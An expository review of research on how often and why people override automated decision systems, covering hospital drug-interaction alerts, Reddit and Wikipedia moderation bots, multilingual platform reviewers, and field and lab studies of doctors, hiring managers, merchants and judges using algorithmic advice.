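McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, tested nineteen systems at thirteen sites by entering the same kinds of simulated orders, using drug pairs from a federally sponsored list of high-priority interactions. Overall, 69% of the pairs produced an alert, but individual systems ranged from 27% (4 of 15) to 93% (14 of 15). Some alerts interrupted the prescriber, while others only appeared on the screen. Results differed even between systems from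 the same vendor, so two hospitals that buy the same product can get different warnings.

Because the orders were simulated, these differences cannot come from patients or prescribers. They affect override rates because a hospital that has no alert for a dangerous drug pair will have no overrides for it, even if its doctors prescribe the combination every day. Passive alerts may also leave no response in the log, depending on how the system records them.

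Changing a system's settings locally does not necessarily help. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era: No evidence of progress* (2017) measured how often clinicians overrode inpatient medication alerts in a commercial system and assessed the hospitals' own efforts to customize it.

### Override rates at ten US sites

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers every drug-interaction alert that ten US health-care organizations showed in 2016. Prescribers overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts. The table gives the figures for each site, which the researchers numbered to keep them anonymous.

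| Site | Alerts | Override rate | Overrides with a coded reason | Reasons on the site's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 521,197 | 95% | 44% | 7 |
| 2 | 133,649 | 92% | 12% | 100 |
| 3 | 37,333 | 65% | 17% | 6 |
| 4 | 59,295 | 95% | 18% | 6 |
| 5 | 122,659 | 79% | 27% | 6 |
| 6 | 1,434,937 | 93% | 100% (required) | 16 |
| 7 | 311,657 | 88% | 8% | 3 |
| 8 | 164,720 | 86% | 81% | 9 |
| 9 | 206,765 | 90% | 100% (required) | 21 |
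| 10 | 104,136 | 90% | 82% | 3 |

Nearly half of the alerts come from site 6, so the overall override rate of 91% is close to that site's rate. The plain average of the ten sites is 87%. Prescribers accepted more than one alert in three at site 3 and fewer than one in twenty at site 1. The odds of an override were about eleven times as high at site 1 as at site 3, but these sites are the two extremes. Across all ten sites, the variance of the log odds is about 0.54, which gives a median odds ratio of about 2.0. With so many alerts, chance explains almost none of this variation, but ten sites are too few to estimate it precisely, and the median odds ratio is not adjusted for differences in patients or alerts.

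Differences in alert settings alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose doctors at two hospitals accept 40% of serious alerts and 5% of minor ones. If the first hospital shows 1,000 serious alerts and no minor ones, its override rate is 60%. If the second shows the same 1,000 serious alerts plus 4,000 minor ones, its override rate is 88%, even though its doctors respond to each type of alert in the same way.

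Restricting alerts to serious interactions does not guarantee that doctors will accept them, though. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found that prescribers overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Differences in settings also can't explain all differences in overriding, since prescribers in the study by Beeler and colleagues varied widely in how they responded to the same types of warning. The ten-site data can't show how much each factor contributes, because the researchers received only totals from each site. A breakdown by drug pair would help researchers compare how prescribers at different sites respond to the same warning.

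### What the recorded reasons can and cannot explain

The reasons that prescribers give for overriding don't resolve this difficulty, because the sites offered different lists of reasons. The ten sites had 177 reasons on their lists, from 3 at two sites to 100 at another, which Wright and colleagues sorted into twelve categories. No category was available at every site. Prescribers most often chose a reason of the type "will monitor or take precautions", although only five sites offered one. A doctor at one of the other five who planned to monitor the patient would have had to choose something else, such as "benefit outweighs risk", or give no reason. Recorded reasons could therefore differ between sites even where doctors were thinking the same way.

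Many of the override reasons offered to prescribers did not apply to the alert. Seven sites used lists that included reasons meant for other kinds of warning, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Prescribers chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, or in about 4% of the overrides that had a reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that many prescribers pick the first reason or a random one to get past the screen. If so, some of the reasons that look relevant are also uninformative.

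If the recorded reasons are accurate, a large share of overrides were probably not rejections of the warning. In about 45% of the overrides with a reason, prescribers recorded that they would monitor the patient or take precautions, had adjusted or would adjust the dose, or would follow the advice in some other way, such as by stopping the other drug. The log counts these as overrides because the order went ahead. Prescribers may not always have followed through, because in most systems ordering a blood test or stopping the other drug takes another step, which a busy doctor may forget.

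Two thirds of the recorded reasons came from site 6, one of the two sites that required a reason for every override, so the 45% mostly reflects that site's prescribers and menu. The two sites that required a reason did not have low override rates (93% and 90%), while prescribers at site 3, which had the lowest rate, could leave the reason blank and usually did.

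## Moderators reversing automated decisions in different communities and countries

Hospitals change the settings of software they buy, but the volunteers who run a Reddit community can write the word lists that determine what its bots remove, so they review the output of a system they partly built. Global platforms such as Facebook and TikTok control their systems centrally and use reviewers in many countries, often through outsourcing companies, but disclose little about what those reviewers decide. The best figures on moderators overriding automated decisions therefore come from volunteer communities. Most evidence on the global platforms concerns who the reviewers are and what makes their decisions difficult.

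### From an automated flag to a human decision

When someone posts a comment or a video, software may check it against a list of banned words, against digital fingerprints of known images, or with a classifier trained on earlier decisions. If the software flags the post, it either removes it immediately or puts it in a queue for a person to review. After an immediate removal, a reviewer may look at the post only if the author complains. Sometimes a more senior person reverses the reviewer's decision.

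Language can affect the outcome before a reviewer sees the post. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. They found that automated models handled Maghrebi dialects worse than other popular Arabic dialects. Companies sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish or Tamil posts into English before review, and moderators of Tamil posts did not always know the original language. A reviewer who reads only a bad translation may confirm a removal that a native speaker would reverse.

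The right decision depends partly on local law and local rules. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, note that EU countries still largely decide for themselves which content is illegal, so a platform may have to hide a post in one country but not in another. TikTok also writes different rules for different regions. Its moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it if it came from Tunisia. Videos about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, could stay up if they came from Kenya but not if they came from Tanzania. A moderator who restores a Kenyan khat video and confirms the removal of a Tanzanian one has applied the rules correctly, but the two decisions would look inconsistent in a log that did not record each video's country.

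Reviewers may also disagree with the rule itself. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, Arab annotators judged posts both against Facebook's rules and by their own opinion. They clearly disagreed with Facebook's decisions. Two offices could therefore have different override rates because their staff interpret a rule differently, or because staff at one office follow their own view of what people should be allowed to post.

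### Disputed decisions in 24 Reddit communities

Alipour and colleagues counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. Bots made 44% of the 4.27 million removals and approvals in the logs. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and 46% of the actions in disputed cases were in cases that involved a bot. Humans mostly overrode bots by approving what the bots had removed. When a bot acted first in a disputed case and a human acted last, a human approval directly followed the bot's removal in 93% of the sequences.

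These counts put an upper limit on the override rate. Each time a human directly reverses a bot, the log records two actions, one by each. Disputed cases with a bot contained about 267,000 actions, so they included at most about 133,000 such reversals. Bots took about 1.88 million actions in total, so humans directly reversed at most about 7% of them. Alipour and colleagues write that humans frequently reverse automated removals, which is true within disputed cases, but most bot actions went unchallenged.

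The bots were not necessarily right the other 93% of the time, since in many cases a human may never have checked. Some reversals also weren't judgments about a particular comment. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because the entire conversation was under review. A moderator who reinstates a conversation may approve hundreds of comments without reading them, and each approval counts as an override if a bot had removed the comment.

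The researchers also measured how much a comment's text helped a trained classifier predict the final decision. The text was more informative in disputes that involved a bot than in cases that humans had settled without dispute, so many overrides of bots probably corrected obvious mistakes. In one example, a racism filter caught a harmless comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor", which the writer had used as a joke about being European. The text was less informative in undisputed cases that involved a bot. Some of those decisions may have depended on things outside the text, such as the age of the user's account, but others may have been mistakes that no human noticed.

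### How the communities differ

Alipour and colleagues compare kinds of community, using the comments with a logged reason, but do not estimate the between-site variance in overriding. In gaming communities such as r/KotakuInAction, moderators disagreed about 61% of the cases under general rules on content, while most other communities had few disputes of this kind. In political communities, hate speech was a less common source of dispute, at 15%. The two percentages concern different rules, so the gap between them does not measure how much the communities differ.

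The examples are more helpful than the percentages. One filter enforced a ban on transgender topics by looking for the letters "tren", so it removed a comment containing "entrenched". A filter like this has a high error rate, so even moderately careful moderators will override it often. In political communities, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one whose writer described scrolling through comments "like an idiot", and moderators rarely reversed these removals. This suggests that the moderators caught few of the filters' mistakes, unless those communities wanted to ban the word in every use. The researchers interpret the contrast as a difference in moderation culture, but the moderators may not have looked at the removals.

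Moderators of the same community also disagree with one another. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two earlier studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large discussion communities on Reddit. Pairs of moderators disagreed about 23% of the comments in one study and 13% in the other, though the samples were small (222 and 134). The moderators' judgments also differed from what had happened to the comments in more than a quarter of cases. A small team's override rate may therefore reflect the individuals on it, as in a sales office with one forecaster.

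Experience may matter too. When one human moderator reversed another in the Reddit logs, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a small gap among people whose start dates span more than ten years, and it could also arise because newcomers hesitate to contradict anyone.

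The 24 communities are not typical of Reddit. All had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. The researchers also required at least 250 disputed cases that ended in removal and 250 that ended in approval, which excluded communities where humans hardly ever challenged a bot. Override rates therefore probably vary more across Reddit than within this sample. The logs end in November 2022, before moderators could use today's language models. Each community also configures its own bots, so the override rates reflect responses to different systems.

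### A shared vandalism model on several Wikipedias

Wikipedia comes closer to having one system at many sites. Each language edition has its own community of editors, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, offers them a tool called Automoderator. The tool estimates the risk that an edit will need undoing and reverts the edit if that risk passes a threshold. Editors can override the tool by restoring the edit.

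The foundation's staff discuss the results on Phabricator, a public task tracker. The task *Analyse the reverts on trwiki that were not reverted by Automoderator* covers Turkish Wikipedia in July 2024. Automoderator reverted 39 edits that month, and people reversed about 7% of these, or roughly three. They also reversed 10% of the 4,874 reverts that human users made. With so few Automoderator cases, the tool's underlying rate could easily be higher than the human one.

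Some Wikipedia editions have their own older anti-vandalism bots. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* reports that someone other than the original author reversed 6.2% of bot reverts on Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7% on the Romanian edition. These figures are weak evidence of a difference between the communities. The other percentages on the page imply that the Simple English bot made only 32 reverts in the week studied, so the 6.2% represents two reversals, and the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The two editions also use different bots, and a volunteer who knew the Romanian data had expected a much higher figure there.

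Reversal rates also depend on whose reversals are counted. An earlier analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator found that people undid about 10% of bot reverts on average across nine editions, but some of those people may have been vandals restoring their own edits. Counting vandals as reviewers would make the bot look worse in editions with more persistent vandals.

The same model can make errors at different rates on different Wikipedia editions. Using Indonesian Wikipedia, Wikimedia staff estimated that about 1% of Automoderator's reverts would be wrong at a threshold of 0.87. When they applied this threshold to a week of edits on Simple English Wikipedia, the tool would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits, more than the 509 that people and bots had reverted. The staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that edition. If both communities used this threshold, Simple English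 editors would probably have more wrong reverts to undo.

### Reviewers by language and location

The available numbers for global platforms are mostly about staffing. Papaevangelou and Votta used the platforms' own 2023 reports to compile the number of reviewers who spoke each official EU language. The table shows six of these languages.

| Language | YouTube | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 231 | 81 | 869 |
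| French | 176 | 52 | 687 |
| Polish | 99 | 1 | 208 |
| Dutch | 24 | 1 | 167 |
| Greek | 28 | 0 | 96 |
| Estonian | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The companies count reviewers in different ways, so comparing languages within one platform is safer than comparing platforms. X reported having no reviewers who could read a Greek post and notice that the software had misclassified it. But staffing figures show only who was available to catch errors, and a platform with 869 German-speaking reviewers could still catch only a small share of the errors in German posts. The figures are also broken down by language rather than by office, so they do not show whether German posts went to one site or several.

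Moderators who speak the language of a post may still come from a different country than the person who wrote it. Elswah and colleagues found that Kenyans did most of the moderation in Kiswahili, including for posts from Tanzania, because outsourcing companies preferred to hire locally and avoid visa problems. A Tunisian moderator might receive posts from the Gulf in a less familiar dialect. Several of TikTok's moderators said they often forgot which interpretation applied to which region. The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums avoids some of these problems by giving moderators posts from their own country, but it has only three million users.

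Moderators also told the researchers that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each. People working at this speed would probably often accept the software's suggestion, and offices with higher quotas would probably override it less. The interviews cannot confirm this, because nobody compared moderators' decisions under different quotas.

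The project also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. In the Tamil group, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. These differences match what people said in the interviews, but they don't measure how often moderators overrode automated decisions. Users seldom know whether software or a person removed a post. The groups also post about different things, and Maghrebi users in particular reported many restrictions on posts about the war in Gaza.

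### Disagreement about posts on the Tigray war

Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities measured disagreement directly, using posts about the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Seven people with expert knowledge of the region, including journalists and activists, labeled posts from X, then called Twitter. Their instructions followed X's own policies on hate and violence (Iyer, 2025, *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*). They labeled 340 posts and were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Social media platforms “failed to adequately moderate genocidal content” during Tigray war*).

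The Tigray experts initially disagreed about 71% of the posts. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 13% to 23% in the Reddit studies, which compare two people at a time. If seven people label every post, and each independently departs from the usual answer 16% of the time, at least one of them will depart from it on about 70% of posts, although any given pair will disagree on only about 27%. The experts may therefore have been nearly as consistent as Reddit moderators, despite a harder task.

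Some of their disagreements came from regional differences in usage. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, gives the example of "Woyane". The word means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but people elsewhere in Ethiopia and in Eritrea may use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front. A post attacking "Woyane" could be criticizing the party or attacking Tigrayans as a people, and platforms may protect only the people. Two reviewers who both pass a language test could reasonably make opposite decisions about the post.

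After five rounds of discussion, the experts still disagreed about 40% of posts. Iyer reports that 51% of the labels from majority votes differed from those the experts reached through discussion. It is less clear whether the labels from discussion were better. Experts shared knowledge that others lacked, which should help, but sometimes one person persuaded the rest and may have been wrong.

The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with 15 moderators who worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company. They said the company settled disagreements by majority vote, so the largest ethnic group among the moderators won whether or not it was right. They also said the platform's representatives usually had the final say. If these practices are common, a record of final decisions could make review offices look more alike than their staff's own judgments were. But these accounts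 come from one company and do not show how often a vote or a platform representative changed the result. The seven experts labeled posts without reviewing an automated decision, so their 71% measures disagreement between people, not how often they would override a system.

### Automated and manual decisions across Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to submit them to a public database. Papaevangelou and Votta analyzed 439 million of these statements, which eight large platforms submitted between September 2023 and January 2024. In 99.13% of them, the decision applied across the whole EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Only YouTube, TikTok and X reported decisions that varied by country.

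Manual decisions were slower than automated ones, more often applied to particular countries rather than all of Europe, and more often began with a notice from outside the platform. In France, for example, where TikTok relied more on manual detection, its median delay was more than 30 days. The overall percentages mostly reflect TikTok and Facebook, which together submitted about three quarters of the statements. X's data are unreliable because it told the database that it made every decision manually but described automated moderation in its own reports.

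A decision counts as "uniform" if it applied throughout Europe, so the greater uniformity of automated decisions does not mean that they were more consistent or more accurate. If a filter misread a joke and removed it in every European country, that decision would be uniform. So would the decisions of two reviewers who disagreed about every post, as long as each decision applied throughout Europe.

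Manual and automated decisions also dealt with different material. Of the YouTube items that outside parties reported, more than 99% concerned intellectual property. A film company may own the rights to a film in France but not in Poland, so blocking a video only in France could be correct. Automated systems probably handled more violations of a platform's own rules, which usually apply everywhere. To find out which method worked better, researchers would need to compare both on the same posts and know the correct decisions, but the database has no links to the posts, and none of the eight platforms reported the posts' language.

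The database also cannot provide override rates. It records whether a platform used automation to detect content and to decide what to do about it, but not whether a reviewer disagreed with the software. When a reviewer rejects an automated flag and leaves the post up, the platform has restricted nothing and has no reason to submit a statement, so the most important overrides are missing. Reversals on appeal would fill only part of this gap, because they depend on which users complain.

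It is unclear whether any platform publishes override rates by review site. Papaevangelou and Votta took their staffing figures from the platforms' transparency reports but give no override rate for any office, and Elswah and colleagues needed interviews to learn even where the reviewers worked. The companies presumably have the data, because they time moderators and score their performance. If they published it by office, language and type of rule, outsiders could at least see whether two offices reverse the same kind of flag equally often.

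## Whether the difference lies in the reviewers, and whether it improves decisions

Case mix complicates nearly every comparison based on override logs. Researchers can avoid the problem by showing people in different places the same case, or at least cases from the same pool. Such experiments seldom involve working reviewers at several sites of one organization, but they suggest how much disagreement would remain if every site received identical work. It is harder to tell whether the disagreement improves decisions, because the sites that override most may have the worst cases.

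### One hateful post in ten countries

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed a hateful post to 13,475 people in ten countries and asked what a platform such as Facebook or X should do about it. The post called its targets animals and demanded their punishment. They adapted it from X's example of a post that broke its rules, and had it translated for each country. They varied only whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

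Of all participants, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. The figure ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France, so the odds were about 3.6 times as high in France. The others chose a warning label, reduced visibility or no action. About 14% of American participants would have left the post alone, compared with 3% to 4% of those in South Africa and Brazil.

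People also often disagreed with others in their own country. The national percentages imply a 49% chance that, of two Americans picked at random, one wanted removal or suspension and the other didn't. The chance is 46% for an American and a French person, and 29% for two French people. The American participants therefore disagreed with one another slightly more than with the French, even though the US and France were the two countries furthest apart.

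Participants' values explain part of the disagreement within countries. The gap in support for removal or suspension between people who strongly favored free speech and those who strongly favored protection from harm was 11 percentage points in Slovakia and 30 in Sweden and the United States. If moderators acted on their own opinions, whom a platform hires within a country could therefore matter about as much as which country it hires in.

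Moderators are supposed to apply the platform's rules instead, which is the main reason not to read the results as predicted override rates. The participants were members of the public with no rulebook, and no software had already made a decision for them to accept or reverse. Since the post resembled one that X listed as a violation, trained moderators would probably agree about it much more than the participants did. Personal views may have more influence on ambiguous posts, where the rules leave more to judgment, but the study deliberately used an extreme one.

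The gap between countries also depended on the case. Americans were about 12 points more likely to want removal or suspension when the post attacked someone's sexual orientation than when it attacked someone's gender. The difference was less than 3 points across all ten countries. Moderation offices in two countries could therefore agree about one kind of attack and disagree about another.

### The same kind of advice in Italy and Germany

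The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested how professionals in two countries respond to AI advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers trained models to predict both results from characteristics such as age, education and income.

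Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan. About a third of the professionals received no advice. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, favoring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither.

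The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), does give differences by country. Without advice, German professionals favored German applicants, while Italian professionals showed no preference by nationality in their choices. The fair model did not remove the Germans' preference. The generic model pushed professionals in both countries toward German applicants. It is unclear whether it influenced the Italians or the Germans more, because the report gives different answers in two passages.

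Professionals in Germany and Italy said they relied on the AI to about the same extent, with average ratings of 2.6 in Germany and 2.5 in Italy for banking, and 2.9 and 2.8 for human resources. These ratings are weak evidence that the countries were alike, because the researchers found no significant relation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. The main analysis of what people did pools the two countries. Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

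A company that compared only how often its German and Italian offices followed the fair model could miss the difference in how they treated applicants. For example, both offices might reject 45% of the model's recommendations, but the German office might do so mainly when the model recommended an Italian.

Nationality may not have caused the differences that did appear. In the banking sample, 81% of the Germans were in the highest education group, compared with 43% of the Italians, and 32% of the Germans had never used a decision support system at work, compared with 7% of the Italians. Participants also earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and professionals might take advice more seriously when a real job or loan depended on it.

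### Doctors treating the same patient

Individuals can differ widely even within the same specialty and city. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive-care doctors in London to treat the same six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and paper chart, and a researcher playing the nurse gave scripted answers. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation and could change their doses.

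The doctors chose widely different doses before seeing any advice, although they all had the same information. The researchers advertised to one local hospital trust and ran every session in one simulation suite, so differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain much of this variation. If a hospital installed software that recommended a single dose for each patient, some of its doctors would find the dose about right and others would find it far too high or too low, even before local culture or policy had an effect.

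The spread is not all error, because nobody knows the best doses for a patient with sepsis. Each doctor saw each patient only once, so the study cannot show how much of the spread comes from stable habits and how much from the same doctor choosing differently on different occasions. Doctors who initially chose unusual doses were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

When they were unsure, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. A hospital that relies on junior doctors at night, with no senior colleague nearby, might therefore handle the same recommendation differently from one where help is always available.

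Giving doctors the same advice does not necessarily make their decisions more alike. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed patient records on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw only the record, and for others they also saw an AI recommendation or the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. The doctors' doses became more similar when the suggested dose was lower than what unaided doctors prescribed, but more varied when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors accepted the high dose while others would not go that high. Installing one system across a hospital group could therefore narrow the differences between doctors for some patients and widen them for others.

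Doctors' attitudes to AI barely predicted how close their doses came to the recommendation. A survey of staff's general trust in AI would therefore poorly predict which hospitals will override the system's recommendations.

### Why sites that override more can look worse

Sites override more when the system gives them more wrong outputs, so the sites that override most may not have the best results, even if overriding improves decisions. In the invented example below, two sites each review 1,000 outputs. Reviewers at both sites override 60% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones. Overriding a wrong output always fixes it, and overriding a correct one always creates an error.

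| Per 1,000 outputs | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 30 | 120 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 19 | 16 |
| Total overrides | 49 | 136 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 39 | 96 |

Reviewers at site B removed 104 errors overall, compared with 11 at site A. Site B overrides almost three times as often as site A and still ends up with more than twice as many wrong decisions, but this is not a reason for its staff to trust the system more. If they stopped overriding, the site's errors would rise from 96 to 200.

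The same difficulty made it hard to interpret the lower revenue of Zara managers who often departed from the recommended prices. Adjusting for case mix may not remove it, since reviewers often override the system because of something that nobody recorded and that may also affect the result.

Individual hiring overrides are hard to judge because a company that hires one applicant over another never learns how long the other would have stayed. The prices that Zara's managers rejected are likewise hard to judge because nobody saw what sales they would have produced.

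Random assignment can solve these problems, though how it does so depends on what the organization randomizes. If a platform assigned each flagged post to one of two offices by lottery, both would receive the same mix of posts apart from chance. Any lasting difference in the quality of their decisions would then come from the offices. Overriding the AI might not be the cause, since the better office could also have read the posts more carefully. Organizations can't use this design where people must go to their local branch or clinic.

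Another method is to randomize whether an override takes effect. A retailer could let reviewers propose changes, apply a random half of them, and keep the system's output for the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how the overrides affected results at each site, though a small site might take years to collect enough overrides. Doing this with drug doses would be unethical, since some patients would receive a dose that their doctor thought was wrong.

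Sometimes circumstances come close to random assignment. A duty schedule may determine which reviewer gets a case, or a company may introduce a system at different sites on dates unrelated to their staff. Researchers then have to argue that the groups are comparable.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers decided which professionals received advice, so those with and without it should have been similar. In banking, professionals without advice chose borrowers who repaid an average of 109 points on a loan of 100. The average was 110 with the generic model's advice and 107 with the fair model's. In hiring, candidates chosen without advice solved about 59 sums, compared with about 60 for those chosen with it. Advice made almost no difference to results, presumably because the professionals overrode it so often.

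If the professionals had always followed the generic model, they would have received 120 points instead of 110 and hired people who solved 65 sums instead of 60. With the fair model, the gains would have been 8 points and about one sum. These figures probably overstate how much the professionals lost by overriding the models. The researchers trained the models on the same applicants the professionals later judged and did not set any aside for a final test, so the models probably predicted these applicants' results better than they would predict a new group's.

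### Managers' exceptions to a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined overrides in real hiring decisions at 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. A testing company gave each applicant an online questionnaire and used the answers to rate the applicant green (best), yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could hire anyone they liked.

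The test seems to have contained useful information. Firms introduced it at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for lasting differences between locations. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the median worker who left had stayed only 99 days, and firms paid for several weeks of training.

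Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while an applicant with a higher one went unhired. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

exception rate = exceptions made / exceptions possible

Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow ahead of the seven unhired greens counts as seven exceptions. The maximum is 40, because hiring four yellows would have passed over all ten greens four times. The exception rate is therefore 7/40, or 17.5%. Dividing by the maximum keeps managers from looking stubborn just because they had many jobs to fill or few green applicants.

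The study covers 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. The average exception rate was 22%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between managers. Exception rates also differed systematically between locations.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those hires should have stayed longer. The researchers conclude that managers made many exceptions because of bias or mistaken beliefs, and not only because they were better informed. Using data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, they also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

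This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of locations would be, because the researchers compared managers at the same location who were hiring from similar groups of applicants. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so their treatment of those people is unlikely to explain the shorter stays. But applicants were not randomly assigned to managers. The data also don't include job offers, so if a green applicant declined an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, this would appear as an exception even though the manager had tried to avoid it. A manager might also have made exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak in ways the test had missed. The researchers tried to limit these problems but could not rule them out.

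The result concerns managers' exceptions on average. A manager who made twenty exceptions might have been right about five of them, and an outright ban would lose those five good hires. Because the study compares managers within locations, its main result also does not show whether locations with more exceptions hired worse people. A company with a high-exception branch would have some reason to look into it, but could not conclude from this study that the branch was doing badly.

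### Merchants who could override a retailer's software

Kesavan and Kushwaha come closer to measuring the effect of overrides directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, they report that merchants' overrides of a data-driven decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% at a retailer of replacement car parts.

The average combines opposite effects, since overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining products. One plausible explanation is that the tool relies on past data, which is scarce for a new product, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming old enough to need the part. For a mature product, the tool has a long record and the merchant has less to add.

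A store or region that sells many new products might therefore have good reason to override the tool more often than one that sells mostly old products. But the experiment compares products at different stages, so it doesn't show whether merchants in some places had better judgment than those in others. The 5.77% figure applies only to the overrides these merchants chose to make with this tool. A retailer with a less accurate tool, or merchants who intervened only when they had definite news, might get a different result.

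### Judges in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The tool estimated the risk of releasing each defendant, but judges could still set bail as they saw fit. Stevenson studied the effects of this requirement in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. At the time, there was almost no evidence on how such tools affected detention, crime or racial disparities in practice.

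In the months after the assessment became mandatory, the share of defendants whom judges released without requiring them to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. The Intercept (2020) quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges "were going back to their prior ways". That is a reasonable interpretation, although a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as a change in the kinds of crime before the courts.

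The decline can distort comparisons between sites. If one office received a system last month and another received it five years ago, the first may follow it more closely only because its staff have not yet returned to old habits. An analyst should compare the two offices at the same length of time after launch, or track each one over several years.

Counties also responded differently to the same tool, but this does not show which counties made better decisions. Judges in a county where release rates hardly changed may have ignored the assessment, or they may already have been releasing most low-risk defendants. A rise in releases is not in itself an improvement. To judge whether one county's overrides were better than another's, researchers would need to know how many released defendants missed court or committed new crimes, and how many detained defendants would have done neither. The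 second number is especially hard to learn because people in jail have no opportunity to miss court. Randomly assigning cases to judges within a county would help, since judges with different release rates would then face similar defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare Kentucky's experience with Virginia's and conclude that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. An evaluation in one court is therefore not a reliable guide to the same tool's effects in another.

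### The case for letting local reviewers decide

The hiring and retail studies suggest that reviewers override the system too much on average. This is a weaker argument against local discretion than it may seem, because an organization can allow some overrides and not others. It would do better to keep those that draw on information the system lacks, if it can identify them.

The best evidence that such overrides exist comes from the retailer's growing products, where merchants' changes raised profit in an experiment. Organon's managers provide weaker evidence, because many of them knew something useful but still made the forecasts less accurate. Overrides can also help improve the system itself. For example, health workers' rejections helped the developers of ePOCT+ correct its fever rule for young infants.

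Overrides can also be worth allowing when a reviewer without private information notices a dangerous error. In the intensive-care simulation, one kind of unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A doctor could see the problem from the chart and the monitor alone. Across all six patients, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (their catch rate) and 29% of the safe ones (their false override rate). The catch rate rises to 92% if it includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion.

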